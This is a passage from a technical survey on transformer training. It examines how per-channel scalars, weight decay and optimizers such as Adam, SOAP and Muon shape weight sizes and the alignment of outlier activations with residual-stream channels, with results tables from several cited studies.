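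For a normalization gain, the groups are columns. If the query, key and value matrices share the gain $\gamma_j$, the penalty applies to the combined length of column $j$ in all three effective matrices.

The group lasso also changes the sizes of the rows. Suppose the loss for one row is $\frac12(|V_i|-a)^2$, which is smallest when the row has length $a$, and $\rho=0.1$. With $a=1$, the ordinary L2 penalty gives a length of 0.91 and the group lasso gives 0.90. With $a=0.05$, the L2 penalty gives 0.045 and the group lasso gives exactly zero. A block may therefore stop writing to channels where its contribution matters little.

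### Product parameterizations and sparsity

Statisticians have used this effect deliberately to remove unneeded parameters. In *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, Hoff (2016) wrote each regression coefficient as a product of two numbers and put an L2 penalty on both. He proved that every local minimum of this problem gives a local minimum of the lasso, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to neural networks and to products of more than two factors. Like foldable scalars, the extra factors change how the network trains but not which functions it can compute.

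LayerScale has one scalar for each row of weights instead of one for each weight. *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) covers this case by multiplying each group of weights by $D-1$ scalars. It proves that an L2 penalty on all $D$ factors has the same local minima as a penalty proportional to $|V_i|^{2/D}$. One scalar per group gives the group lasso. Two scalars give the power $2/3$, which favours unequal rows even more strongly.

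These results describe minima, and training can take a long time to get near them. Without a penalty, gradient flow conserves $C_i=\lambda_i^2-|W_i|^2$. With the penalty, $C_i$ shrinks at the rate

$$\dot C_i=-2\rho\,C_i ,$$

which agrees with the general formula in the D-Gating paper. For SGD with $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=10^{-4}$, $C_i$ takes about 35,000 steps to halve. Until it is near zero, the two factors have unequal lengths and the penalty is larger than the group lasso.

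The same researchers saw this in a regression with 40 groups of features, 7 of them informative. The model with one scalar per group matched the group lasso only when the penalty was strong enough to remove the imbalance by the end of training. They also gave scalars to the attention heads of a small GPT trained on Shakespeare. The L2 penalty switched off whole heads, but applying the group lasso directly, with ordinary gradient-based training, did not. Because the groups were heads, the experiment shows that the mechanism works in a transformer but not that it aligns features with the residual stream's channels.

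### Decoupled decay and exempt scalars

Large language models usually differ from this derivation because most train with decoupled decay, as in AdamW, which is not an L2 penalty. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) proved that if AdamW converges when each step uses the full dataset, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for minimizing the original loss with no parameter larger than $1/\rho$ in absolute value. For LayerScale with decay on both factors, the limits are $|\lambda_i|\le1/\rho$ and $|W_{ij}|\le1/\rho$, so an entry of $V$ can be as large as $1/\rho^2$. With a decay coefficient of $\rho=0.1$, that is 100, far above typical weights. These limits depend on the coordinate axes, but they do not penalize the length of each row as the group lasso does.

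Real training uses small, noisy batches and may not converge, so decoupled decay could still act much like a penalty on the factors. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) studied products of two attention matrices under AdamW and found that stronger decay went with lower rank, which an L2 penalty on the two matrices would also favour. However, the experiment did not include per-channel scalars, and the penalty that L2 implies for a product of matrices does not depend on the basis.

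The other difference is that engineers usually exempt scalars from decay. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes decay on all parameters except biases and RMSNorm gains. Even with a true L2 penalty, exempting the scalar removes the group lasso. The penalty on a row is then

$$\frac{\rho}{2}|W_i|^2=\frac{\rho}{2}\,\frac{|V_i|^2}{\lambda_i^2},$$

which we can make as small as we like by enlarging $\lambda_i$ and shrinking $W_i$. Doubling the scalar and halving the row leaves $V_i$ unchanged and divides the penalty by four. Under gradient flow, $C_i$ rises at the rate $2\rho|W_i|^2$, so scale gradually moves from the matrix into the scalar.

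### How noise and decay set the size of the weights

With AdamW, the size of a weight matrix depends heavily on noise in the gradients. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, analysed a row of $n$ weights whose gradients are pure noise. Adam's steps barely depend on the gradients' scale, so each step's noise adds about $\eta^2n$ to the row's squared length, while decay removes about $2\eta\rho|W_i|^2$. The two effects balance when

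$$|W_i|^2\approx\frac{\eta n}{2\rho},\qquad\text{so a typical entry has size}\quad\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\rho}} .$$

With $\eta=10^{-3}$ and $\rho=0.1$, a typical entry is 0.07, and the squared length approaches its final value over about 5,000 steps. Since the final length doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, every row with the same number of weights tends toward the same length, even if some channels matter much more than others. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, by contrast, the final length depends on the gradients.

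Decoupled decay without scalars therefore tends to make channels equal in size. An exempt scalar removes this constraint, because the effective row has length

$$|V_i|\approx|\lambda_i|\sqrt{\frac{\eta n}{2\rho}}$$

and the scalar can adjust it. The scalar does not change how fast the row turns once the balance has formed. Kosson and colleagues predict an average turn of $\sqrt{2\eta\rho(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$ per step, which is 0.19 degrees for these values and $\beta_1=0.9$. Multiplying a row by a fixed scalar leaves this angle unchanged.

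Real gradients also contain a signal, which can make a row longer or shorter than the noise model predicts. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that this model does not accurately predict how weight sizes change during training, although they often settle near the predicted values. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) derives a similar balance for Muon, in which decay determines both the final size of a matrix and the angle it turns at each step.

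### What learnable multipliers change

Velikanov and colleagues regard this balance as a defect, because the optimizer's settings determine the size of the weights even when another size would fit the data better. Their learnable multipliers let training adjust the scale to fit the data. They tested the multipliers in a half-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with a state-space model (SSM), another way of moving information between tokens.

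In their first experiment, they varied $\sqrt{\eta/\rho}$ for the output matrix, which produces the token scores, while keeping $\eta\rho$ constant so that the matrix would turn at the same rate. With the final normalization gain frozen at 1, the loss rose clearly when the predicted matrix size was very small or very large. With a learned gain, either shared by all channels or separate for each, the loss stayed stable. The matrix stayed close to its predicted size in nearly every run. The exception was the frozen gain with a very small predicted size, where the weights grew beyond that size to produce large enough scores.

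To test whether noise was responsible, Velikanov and colleagues ran AdamW on random gradients with the same settings. The simulated matrix sizes matched the real ones throughout training when decay was strong, and came close when it was weak. The simulated multiplier sizes were very different from the real ones. This is good evidence that the noise balance does not set the size of the multipliers, although it does not explain why.

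In the second experiment, the researchers froze the gains at the start of every block and varied the predicted size of the three matrices in each MLP. Larger sizes raised the loss. When they added one learned scalar to each matrix, the scalars compensated and the loss stayed stable. Adam and Muon gave nearly identical results. Without the scalars, other parts of the model partly made up for the imbalance. For example, the attention matrices and some vector parameters in the SSM blocks grew.

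Both experiments support the claim that weight decay can hold a matrix at a poor overall scale. They don't show that per-channel scalars are needed, since one scalar per matrix was enough to stabilize the loss.

Velikanov and colleagues found evidence for per-channel differences by comparing row lengths in models with and without row and column multipliers. They looked at the matrices that feed the attention and SSM blocks and the gates of the MLPs. The effective rows within a layer had very similar lengths in models without multipliers, and much more varied lengths in models with them.

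This wider spread is per-channel structure, but Velikanov and colleagues did not test whether features align with the channels, and row lengths alone cannot show whether they do. The identity matrix and a 45-degree rotation both have rows of length 1, but only the identity sends each of two input features to its own channel. Multiplying the rotation's rows by 3 and 1 makes their lengths unequal, yet each output still mixes both features equally. The measured rows also belong to channels inside the blocks, such as MLP hidden units. For residual-stream channels, one would instead measure the row lengths of the matrices that write to the stream and the column lengths of those that read from it.

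The researchers then trained the model on 200 billion tokens with and without row and column multipliers. The table shows scores in percent, and the average covers seven benchmarks. BBH tests reasoning, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU mainly tests knowledge.

| Training | Average | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 30.80 | 9.70 | 48.35 | 44.18 |
| Adam with multipliers | 32.01 | 12.03 | 49.10 | 45.33 |
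| Muon | 31.88 | 10.13 | 48.02 | 47.98 |
| Muon with multipliers | 32.98 | 13.52 | 50.63 | 47.96 |

The multipliers raised the average by 1.21 points under Adam and 1.10 under Muon, about as much as switching from Adam to Muon did. Each score is an average over checkpoints from the end of training, which reduces evaluation noise but not variation between training runs. TII, the institute behind the Falcon models, has since released a family of very small models trained with both the multipliers and Muon.

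Escaping the noise balance may explain only part of the improvement, because multipliers also change the optimizer's updates when there is no decay. In shorter runs, the advantage of multipliers grew while the learning rate was constant and shrank slightly as the learning rate fell. This fits the noise explanation, since a lower learning rate reduces noise. But in models without multipliers, tuning the decay of different matrices separately had no clear benefit beyond tuning their learning rates, although we might expect it to help if poorly chosen weight sizes were the main problem. Velikanov and colleagues suggest that the tuned values, which came from an earlier project, did not suit their training data.

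Row multipliers on the output matrix, which scale each token's score separately, made the model worse. Scalar multipliers also had no benefit or did harm at first, because their large gradients triggered gradient clipping. Leaving the multipliers out of the clipping calculation solved this.

Other methods separate the size of each row from its direction without adding scalars to the forward pass, so there is nothing to fold into the weights. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest row length drove the growth of weight matrices under Muon in a model with 500 million parameters, and that freezing the row lengths stopped this growth. The paper's optimizer therefore stores the length of each row, which corresponds to one output channel, as a separate variable and trains it with Adam, while Muon trains the directions. It reached lower perplexity than Muon in models with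 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and its results were less sensitive to weight decay.

### Drift from redundant multipliers

Without weight decay on the multipliers, one of two redundant multipliers can keep growing while the other shrinks, which makes low-precision training unstable. Velikanov and colleagues observed this drift in the query and key multipliers, whose product stayed stable. The outputs of all blocks can also grow together, because the final normalization removes their common scale.

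Removing the redundant multipliers would prevent the first kind of drift, but the researchers found that this slightly worsened performance. They instead applied a small decay of $2\times10^{-3}$ to all multipliers, which suppressed both kinds of drift. Under Adam, this decay keeps two factors similar in size. It subtracts more from the larger factor, and if the loss requires the same product, Adam restores that product by moving both factors about equally far.

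The small decay also pushes both a row and its multiplier somewhat toward zero. If the decay were an L2 penalty with coefficients $\rho_\lambda$ and $\rho_W$, the minimum penalty on row $i$ would be $\sqrt{\rho_\lambda\rho_W}\,|V_i|$. With $\rho_\lambda=2\times10^{-3}$ and $\rho_W=0.1$, the coefficient is 0.014, a seventh of its value when both factors have a decay of 0.1. The actual decay is decoupled, so this only roughly indicates its strength.

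### Zero-centred gains

Normalization gains offer an especially clean way to separate the effect of decay from the effect of the parameterization. Instead of storing a gain $\gamma_j$ that starts at 1, we can store $w_j$, start it at 0 and use

$$\gamma_j=1+w_j .$$

The gradients for $w_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are identical, so SGD and Adam change both by the same amount at every step, and in exact arithmetic the training runs are the same. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained both versions with decay only on the weight matrices. Their losses differed by 0.0015 nats, which the study used as an estimate of numerical noise.

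Decay on the stored parameter breaks this equivalence. Leaving out the gradient, one step of decoupled decay gives

$$\gamma_j\to(1-\eta\rho)\gamma_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma_j\to\gamma_j-\eta\rho(\gamma_j-1).$$

If the optimizer stores the gain $\gamma_j$ directly, weight decay pulls it toward zero. If the optimizer instead stores a zero-centred parameter $w_j$, with $\gamma_j = 1 + w_j$, decay pulls the gain toward 1. A gain of 3 shrinks in both cases, but a gain of 0.5 shrinks in the first and grows in the second. When all gains equal 1, the normalization treats all directions alike.

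An L2 penalty on $w_j$ also avoids penalizing small columns as strongly as a group lasso does. For an effective column of length $v$, the lowest penalty is $\frac{\rho}{2}$ times the minimum of $(\gamma-1)^2+v^2/\gamma^2$ over $\gamma$. With $v=0.1$, this minimum is 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary L2 penalty without a gain and 0.2 when the penalty pulls the gain toward zero. The penalty on small columns is therefore almost the same as in a network without gains, while the penalty on very long columns approaches that of a group lasso.

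Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement describes this change in a released language model with 80 billion parameters. Some gains in its predecessor, Qwen3, had become abnormally large, so the developers adopted zero-centred gains and applied weight decay to them. MaxText, a software library for language models, implements the Qwen3-Next gain as 1 plus a learned scale that starts at zero. Qwen3 also has gains after query and key normalization. These gains do not fold into weights, but decay acts the same way on gains that do.

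Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, tested the method in a model with 500 million parameters. Decay on $w$ slightly reduced the variance of the gains in every layer, and the reduction was larger when they multiplied the gains' learning rate by 10 or 100. Performance differences were mostly within noise. In released models, they found that the average gain in some Gemma 3 layers reached about 300. They suggest that gains without decay may absorb scale from matrices with decay, as the derivation for exempt scalars predicts. However, they did not reproduce such large gains in their own training.

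Storage precision can also make the two versions differ, even without decay. In bfloat16, the spacing just above 1 is about 0.008, so adding 0.001 to a gain of 1 leaves it unchanged. But bfloat16 can store $w=0.001$ with a rounding error well under 1%, so small updates to $w$ can accumulate. Training code that keeps the gains in 32-bit precision largely avoids this difference.

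## Whether the optimizer or the forward pass aligns features with coordinates

Per-channel scalars are only one possible cause of special channels. Adam's entry-by-entry division could produce them in a network without such scalars, and so could parts of the forward pass. Comparing these explanations requires asking separately why a few directions in the residual stream carry very large activations and why those directions lie along single channels. Elhage and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023.

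Later work sometimes treats evidence about why outliers align with channels as evidence about why they are large. *S2D* (2026), a method for making models easier to quantize, describes the extreme size of outliers as mainly an artifact of optimization, citing experiments in which a change of basis removed the outliers without hurting performance. But a rotation can spread a large direction over all the channels without making it any smaller. The experiments show that a model can perform well without the alignment, but it may still need the large direction.

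### Separating size from orientation

An identity from He and colleagues makes the distinction exact. Let $X$ hold the activations of $n$ tokens in $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1, and let $C=X^\top X/n$. The diagonal entry $C_{jj}$ is then the mean square of channel $j$, and their kurtosis measure is $K=\frac1d\sum_j C_{jj}^2$. Adding the off-diagonal entries gives

$$T=\frac1d\sum_{j,k}C_{jk}^2=K+\frac1d\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2 .$$

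The total $T$ depends only on inner products between tokens, so rotating the stream does not change it. It equals 1 when the activations spread evenly over all directions and $d$ when they all lie along one line. Rotation can change $K$, which equals $T$ when the channels are uncorrelated and can always be reduced to 1 by choosing other axes. $T$ therefore measures how strongly a few directions dominate, while $K$ also depends on whether those directions match the channels.

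A short calculation by hand shows what to expect without alignment. Averaged over random rotations, $K$ is

$$\frac{d+2T}{d+2},$$

which always lies between 1 and 3. Suppose all activations in a stream of 1,024 channels lie along one line. $K$ is 1,024 if the line is a channel, but only about 3 if its direction is random. A value far above 3 is therefore evidence of alignment, while a low value does not rule out large directions. The plain kurtosis of single activation vectors has the same limitation.

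### Rotating the stream during training

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. They counted any activation above 6 in absolute value as an outlier, and a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels with outliers in their test batch. Rotating the trained weights hardly changed the loss, so the forward pass did not rely on these channels. To test whether training relied on them, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write.

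| Rotations during training | Kurtosis in the stream's coordinates | Kurtosis in the coordinates the layers read |
|---|---|---|
| None | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

The shared-rotation result follows from a change of coordinates. If the rotation also applies to the embedding and unembedding, every matrix reads and writes the stream directly in the rotated coordinates. This is the original model, so it must train the same way apart from rounding. The experiment therefore tests numerical precision, not Adam. It shows that alignment follows the axes in which the optimizer stores the weights, even when the stream uses other axes.

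In the model with independent rotations, the optimizer still treats each entry of a matrix separately, but a single channel for one matrix is a random mixture of channels for another. The alignment almost disappeared, so a preference for particular axes in one matrix seems to have little effect unless many layers share those axes.

Both models matched the baseline's loss after about a billion tokens. Their normalization had a single scale, so per-channel gains cannot explain the results. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, at one size, and did not try another optimizer. They considered Adam the most likely remaining cause but said another mechanism was still possible.

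### Replacing Adam with SGD

In one experiment, a 12-million-parameter language model was trained on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories, with either Adam or SGD with momentum. Its excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Since the losses matched, less learning is unlikely to explain why the SGD model lacked outlier channels. But this is one comparison in a very small model, and an excess kurtosis near 0 cannot show whether the SGD model had large directions not aligned with the coordinate axes.

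Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a similar comparison in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Their main variant has no biases, uses single-scale RMSNorm, and replaces the softmax in attention with softmax-1. In ordinary softmax, each head's attention weights sum to 1, and heads with nothing useful to attend to often put most of that weight on the first token. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, so a head can give little weight to every token.

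| Optimizer | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | Softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | Softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | Softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726.4 |

SGD ran eight times as long as the other optimizers. With momentum, it reached a lower perplexity than Adam, yet its kurtosis was only 5.0, so undertraining cannot explain the difference here either. The run without momentum is weaker evidence because its perplexity was much worse. RMSProp divides by the root of the average squared gradient, as Adam does, but has no momentum. Its high kurtosis suggests that the division is enough to cause strong alignment.

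### Keeping Adam but changing its axes

Replacing Adam with SGD changes the speed and length of training as well as how the optimizer treats the coordinate axes. Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam avoids most of this problem. It multiplies each parameter's gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's averages and division in the new coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back, leaving the forward pass unchanged. In a model with softmax-1 and a single-scale norm, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 in the same number of steps and at nearly the same perplexity. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, switching to both OrthoAdam and softmax-1 lowered the kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, with perplexity essentially unchanged.

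The kurtosis of 323 in the last row of the table is harder to explain. Softmax acts on attention scores, not on the channels of the stream, so it does not break the stream's rotation symmetry. If OrthoAdam's random matrices favour no orientation and rotate the stream side of every weight matrix, the kurtosis should be about 3 with either kind of softmax. The higher value means that something else in the setup still distinguished the channels, and the researchers did not identify it.

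In longer runs at the same size, the remaining alignment was mostly at the first token. With ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 142 to 20 for later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 for the first. The pressure to attend to the first token could explain why that token has a very large activation along one direction, but not why that direction lies on a channel. Giving the norm per-channel gains also brought back high kurtosis, even with softmax-1.

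The largest activations can be used to check roughly whether the large directions shrank or only turned. In the 350-million-parameter model, the largest activation after the first token fell from 3,801 to 333 when both the optimizer and the softmax changed. A vector of length 3,801 that points in a random direction in 1,024 channels has a largest coordinate of about 410, so turning could account for most of the drop. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 7,051 to 132. Turning alone would leave about 570, so the large directions must also have shrunk. Because the softmax changed too, the optimizer may not have caused the shrinkage.

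Kaul and colleagues also noticed that outlier channels have unusually large weights in the matrices that write to them. In an Adam-trained model, these weights had unusually small averages of squared gradients. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so they argue that it takes disproportionately large steps in those channels. The causation could also run the other way. The gradient that passes back through RMSNorm is perpendicular to the activation vector, apart from the effect of the gains. If one channel dominates that vector, its gradient is close to zero, so a large channel would have small squared gradients whatever made it large.

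He and colleagues tested SOAP, an optimizer that estimates the main directions of each matrix's gradients, applies Adam in those coordinates and rotates the step back. When the gradients rotate, their main directions rotate with them, so the step for a matrix does not depend on the original axes. In 130-million-parameter models whose normalization had no learned gains, SOAP produced much lower kurtosis than AdamW. The same change of axes also lowered kurtosis for Adafactor, so the choice of axes is a more likely explanation than the details of either optimizer.

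Their larger set of comparisons used a 125-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens. Pre-LN, the usual arrangement, puts LayerNorm and its per-channel gains at the start of each block. The OP ("Outlier Protected") block removes these normalization layers. All runs in the table omit dropout. The kurtosis is their per-channel measure $K$, averaged over layers.

| Optimizer and settings | Pre-LN kurtosis | Pre-LN perplexity | OP kurtosis | OP perplexity |
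|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, $\eta=4\times10^{-4}$, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | 46.7 | 15.53 | 7.1 | 15.15 |
| AdamW, $\eta=10^{-3}$, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | 61.4 | 15.40 | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| AdamW, $\eta=10^{-3}$, $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 6.0 | 14.89 |
| SOAP, $\eta=10^{-3}$, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | 5.1 | 14.80 | 1.2 | 14.71 |

The fourth row differs from the third in both optimizer and $\epsilon$, because the SOAP run returns $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. At equal $\epsilon$, SOAP lowers the Pre-LN kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1, a larger drop than from the third row's 43.6. Perplexity also improves, so the reduction in outliers does not come from the model learning less. The researchers repeated the later quantization step with three random seeds but report only one kurtosis value for each trained model.

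A layer average of 5.1 is still above the range for randomly oriented directions, so SOAP probably left some alignment. The LayerNorm gains are one possible source, because they break rotation equivariance under any optimizer. In a third architecture, which adds gates to the attention layers, SOAP lowered kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7 at equal $\epsilon$. AdamW with the larger $\epsilon$ reached a similar value, 16.0.

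Another way to test Adam's division is to raise $\epsilon$, because a large enough $\epsilon$ makes Adam behave like SGD with momentum. In these experiments, the larger $\epsilon$ reduced kurtosis in every architecture and also improved perplexity. In a Pre-Norm model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower, so part of that reduction may come from slower learning.

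Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, in one case without slowing convergence. This is weaker evidence about orientation, since Adam depends on the axes at any learning rate. He and colleagues expanded the change in kurtosis at each step in powers of the learning rate and found that the higher-order terms account for most of the growth in kurtosis. Those terms shrink faster than the learning rate, which fits with the finding that a modest reduction can help.

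Changing the optimizer for the hidden matrices does not always remove outliers. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) found that replacing Adam with Muon alone left substantial outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. This may be consistent with the OrthoAdam and SOAP results, because Adam normally still trains the embedding and the gains in Muon runs.

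### How much Adam benefits from the usual axes

If Adam aligns features with channels, the alignment might help it train. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* measured how much Adam depends on the usual axes. The experiments rotated the gradients, had AdamW compute its step in the rotated coordinates, and then rotated the step back. Randomly rotating the entire parameter space slowed training by 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and by 96% for a small image transformer, but barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

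These results show that Adam makes use of the axes in which a transformer's weights are stored. They do not show that Adam needs special channels in the residual stream, because a global rotation also mixes weights from different layers and neurons. The experiments did not include measurements of kurtosis either.

Their narrower rotations are more relevant to the stream. One version rotated only among weights leading into the same neuron, and this did not slow training. In a matrix that takes the stream as input, those weights correspond to different stream channels, so Adam seems to gain little from the stream's axes there.

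Rotations that mix the weights leaving the same input neuron did slow training. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, such a rotation again mixes stream channels. In an MLP's first matrix, it mixes hidden units instead, and the activation function fixes their axes. The slowdown could come from either kind of mixing.

This may explain why the models of Elhage and colleagues trained just as well with independent rotations, which affected only the stream side of each matrix and not the MLP's hidden units. Rotations based on the singular vectors of the gradients, updated every 200 steps, worked better than random ones, and GPT-2 trained faster with them than with ordinary Adam.

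### Removing normalization while keeping Adam

The OP block provides the strongest evidence that Adam is not the whole explanation. He et al. removed the usual normalization layers. To keep training stable, they scaled down each block's output by a factor that shrinks with depth and controlled the attention scores, usually by normalizing queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, the OP and Pre-LN models both reached a perplexity of 13.9 with AdamW, but kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 in one Pre-LN layer and at only about 20 in the OP model. At 7 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion tokens, the OP model matched the Pre-Norm model's loss, and its kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 for the Pre-Norm model.

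He and colleagues present this as a correction to the 2023 experiments, which had ruled out normalization as a cause of the outliers. Those experiments removed the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm, and the outliers remained. Normalization could still contribute in a way that doesn't depend on the axes, for example by making a few directions more likely to become very large. Adam could then align those directions with the channels.

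In the Pre-LN layer with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between the activations of different tokens rose above 0.8. This puts $T$ above $0.64d$, so a few directions dominated the activations in any basis. Scaling down the block outputs lowered both the correlations and the kurtosis. The researchers also report that the link between correlation and kurtosis depends on whether the optimizer works entry by entry, as we would expect if the optimizer sets the orientation of the dominant directions.

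The runs at 125 million parameters also fit this account. With AdamW, the OP model's kurtosis was 12.0, well above the range for randomly oriented directions, so some alignment remained without the normalization layers. With SOAP it fell to 1.2. In a randomly oriented stream of 768 channels, a kurtosis of 1.2 corresponds to $T\approx78$, so the SOAP model could still have directions at least as dominant as those in the AdamW run. Computing $T$ for the trained models would show whether SOAP shrinks large directions or only turns them away from the channels.

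However, the OP experiments do not isolate the effect of normalization, because they also scale down the block outputs. This reduces outliers even in a Pre-LN model and may account for part of the improvement. He and colleagues themselves attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between Pre-Norm layers and optimizers that work entry by entry. Large directions may also be useful because, as Qiu and colleagues argue, outliers rescale the other channels. But without per-channel gains, a large direction raises the RMS just as much when it lies off the coordinate axes, so rescaling would explain the size of these directions but not their alignment with coordinates.

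### Activation functions that create their own axes

The forward pass can also align features with coordinates when the optimizer isn't Adam. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) trained small autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, on MNIST and CIFAR. Training used gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian initial weights and no normalization or regularization, so the activation function was the only intended source of special axes.

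Bird used activation functions that apply tanh along chosen directions instead of along the usual coordinates. In one network with 24 neurons and 48 chosen directions, Bird measured alignment by rotating a narrow cone through the plane containing each pair of chosen directions and counting the activation vectors inside it. After training, the vectors clustered around the chosen directions, not the usual coordinates. The untrained network showed no such clusters. The measured layer came before any activation function, so the clusters came from the encoder's learned weights rather than from tanh acting directly on the activations.

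A second experiment tested whether removing the special directions also removes the clusters. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh, applied to each coordinate, with a version that depends only on the vector's length:

$$f_{\text{coordinate}}(x)_i=\tanh(x_i),\qquad f_{\text{length}}(x)=\tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The functions agree along the coordinate axes but differ elsewhere. For $(2,0)$, both give $(0.96,0)$. If we rotate the input to $(1.41,1.41)$, the ordinary version gives $(0.89,0.89)$, which has length 1.26, while the length-based version still gives a vector of length 0.96. Activations tended to form tight clusters arranged around the axes in networks with the ordinary version, and to stay smoothly spread in networks with the length-based version. Bird found the same contrast with variants of leaky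 ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs.

These experiments show that Adam is not necessary for alignment in general, though the networks were small and their tasks simple. The results apply most directly to the hidden units of a transformer's MLP. No activation function acts directly on the residual stream, so the mechanism Bird tested cannot single out the stream's channels. Bird also lists normalization and the optimizer as possible sources of special axes, and excluded both from the experiment.

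The optimizer can still matter when the forward pass already distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. He and colleagues trained an MLP image classifier with Adam and with SGD, and found less severe outliers with SGD, although the two trained at similar speeds. Both runs used the same activation function, so it cannot account for the difference.

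## Experiments that add or remove only the per-channel scalars

Keeping the optimizer fixed and changing only the normalization gains is a narrower test than changing the optimizer, which affects training speed, weight size and much else in addition to how the axes are treated. The gains at the start of each block can be folded into the weights that follow, and they are initialized to 1, so models with and without them can compute the same functions and begin with identical outputs. If one model then develops more alignment with the axes than the other, the difference comes from how the gains affect training.

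### Removing the gains under Adam

Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm in their Adam-trained model with an RMSNorm with one learned scale, which removed the per-channel gains and the mean subtraction. The loss stayed the same, and the activations had tails at least as heavy as before, so neither the gains nor the mean subtraction is necessary for the outliers.

He et al. trained 130-million-parameter models using AdamW and either LayerNorm, RMSNorm with per-channel gains, or RMSNorm with no learned parameters. The last two differ only in the gains. The version with no learned parameters had the highest kurtosis, although earlier studies had blamed outliers on LayerNorm's gains and biases. He et al. measured the residual stream before any normalization, so the gains could not directly change the kurtosis. Kaul et al. replaced the per-channel gains in GPT-2 models with a single scale and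 also found that outliers persisted.

These results fit the earlier analysis of equivariance. Adam's entry-by-entry division already breaks the rotation symmetry in every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, so removing the gains doesn't restore that symmetry.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured how Adam keeps large channels large. For each channel, they calculated how strongly the gradient pushes the weights that write to it to grow, relative to the size of those weights. A channel grows only if this push exceeds the weight decay coefficient, which is 0.01 in the Pythia language models they examined. With the raw gradients, the push was about 0.0001 for the large channels. After Adam's division, it exceeded 0.01 for the large channels but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

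This mechanism acts on the matrices that write to the stream, so it may not need gains. But Pythia's LayerNorm has gains, so these measurements alone cannot show that Adam would sustain the large channels without them.

### Removing the gains under Muon

The same change has a large effect when Muon trains the hidden matrices. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with the LLaMA architecture on 100 billion tokens each. In most of their Muon runs, Adam still trained the embeddings, because using Muon for them too slowed training by a further 6%.

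They tested two architectural changes. The first replaces the per-channel gains with one learned number $\gamma$ for each normalization:

$$\mathrm{SSNorm}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

This number is learnable because one fixed scale slowed early training and another made later training unstable. The second change adds a learned square matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. Both matrices start orthogonal and fold into the neighbouring weights after training.

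The table shows the results, with perplexities measured on WikiText-2, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. The last two columns give perplexity after rounding the weights, activations and attention cache to 4 bits, first without and then with a rotation of the MLP's hidden units.

| Optimizer | Gains | Projections | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | At 4 bits | At 4 bits, MLP rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
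| Adam | Per channel | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Per channel | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Single | No | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 | 34.1 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Per channel | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 | 22.3 |
| Muon, Adam on embeddings | Single | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |
| Muon, including embeddings | Per channel | No | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 | 24.8 |

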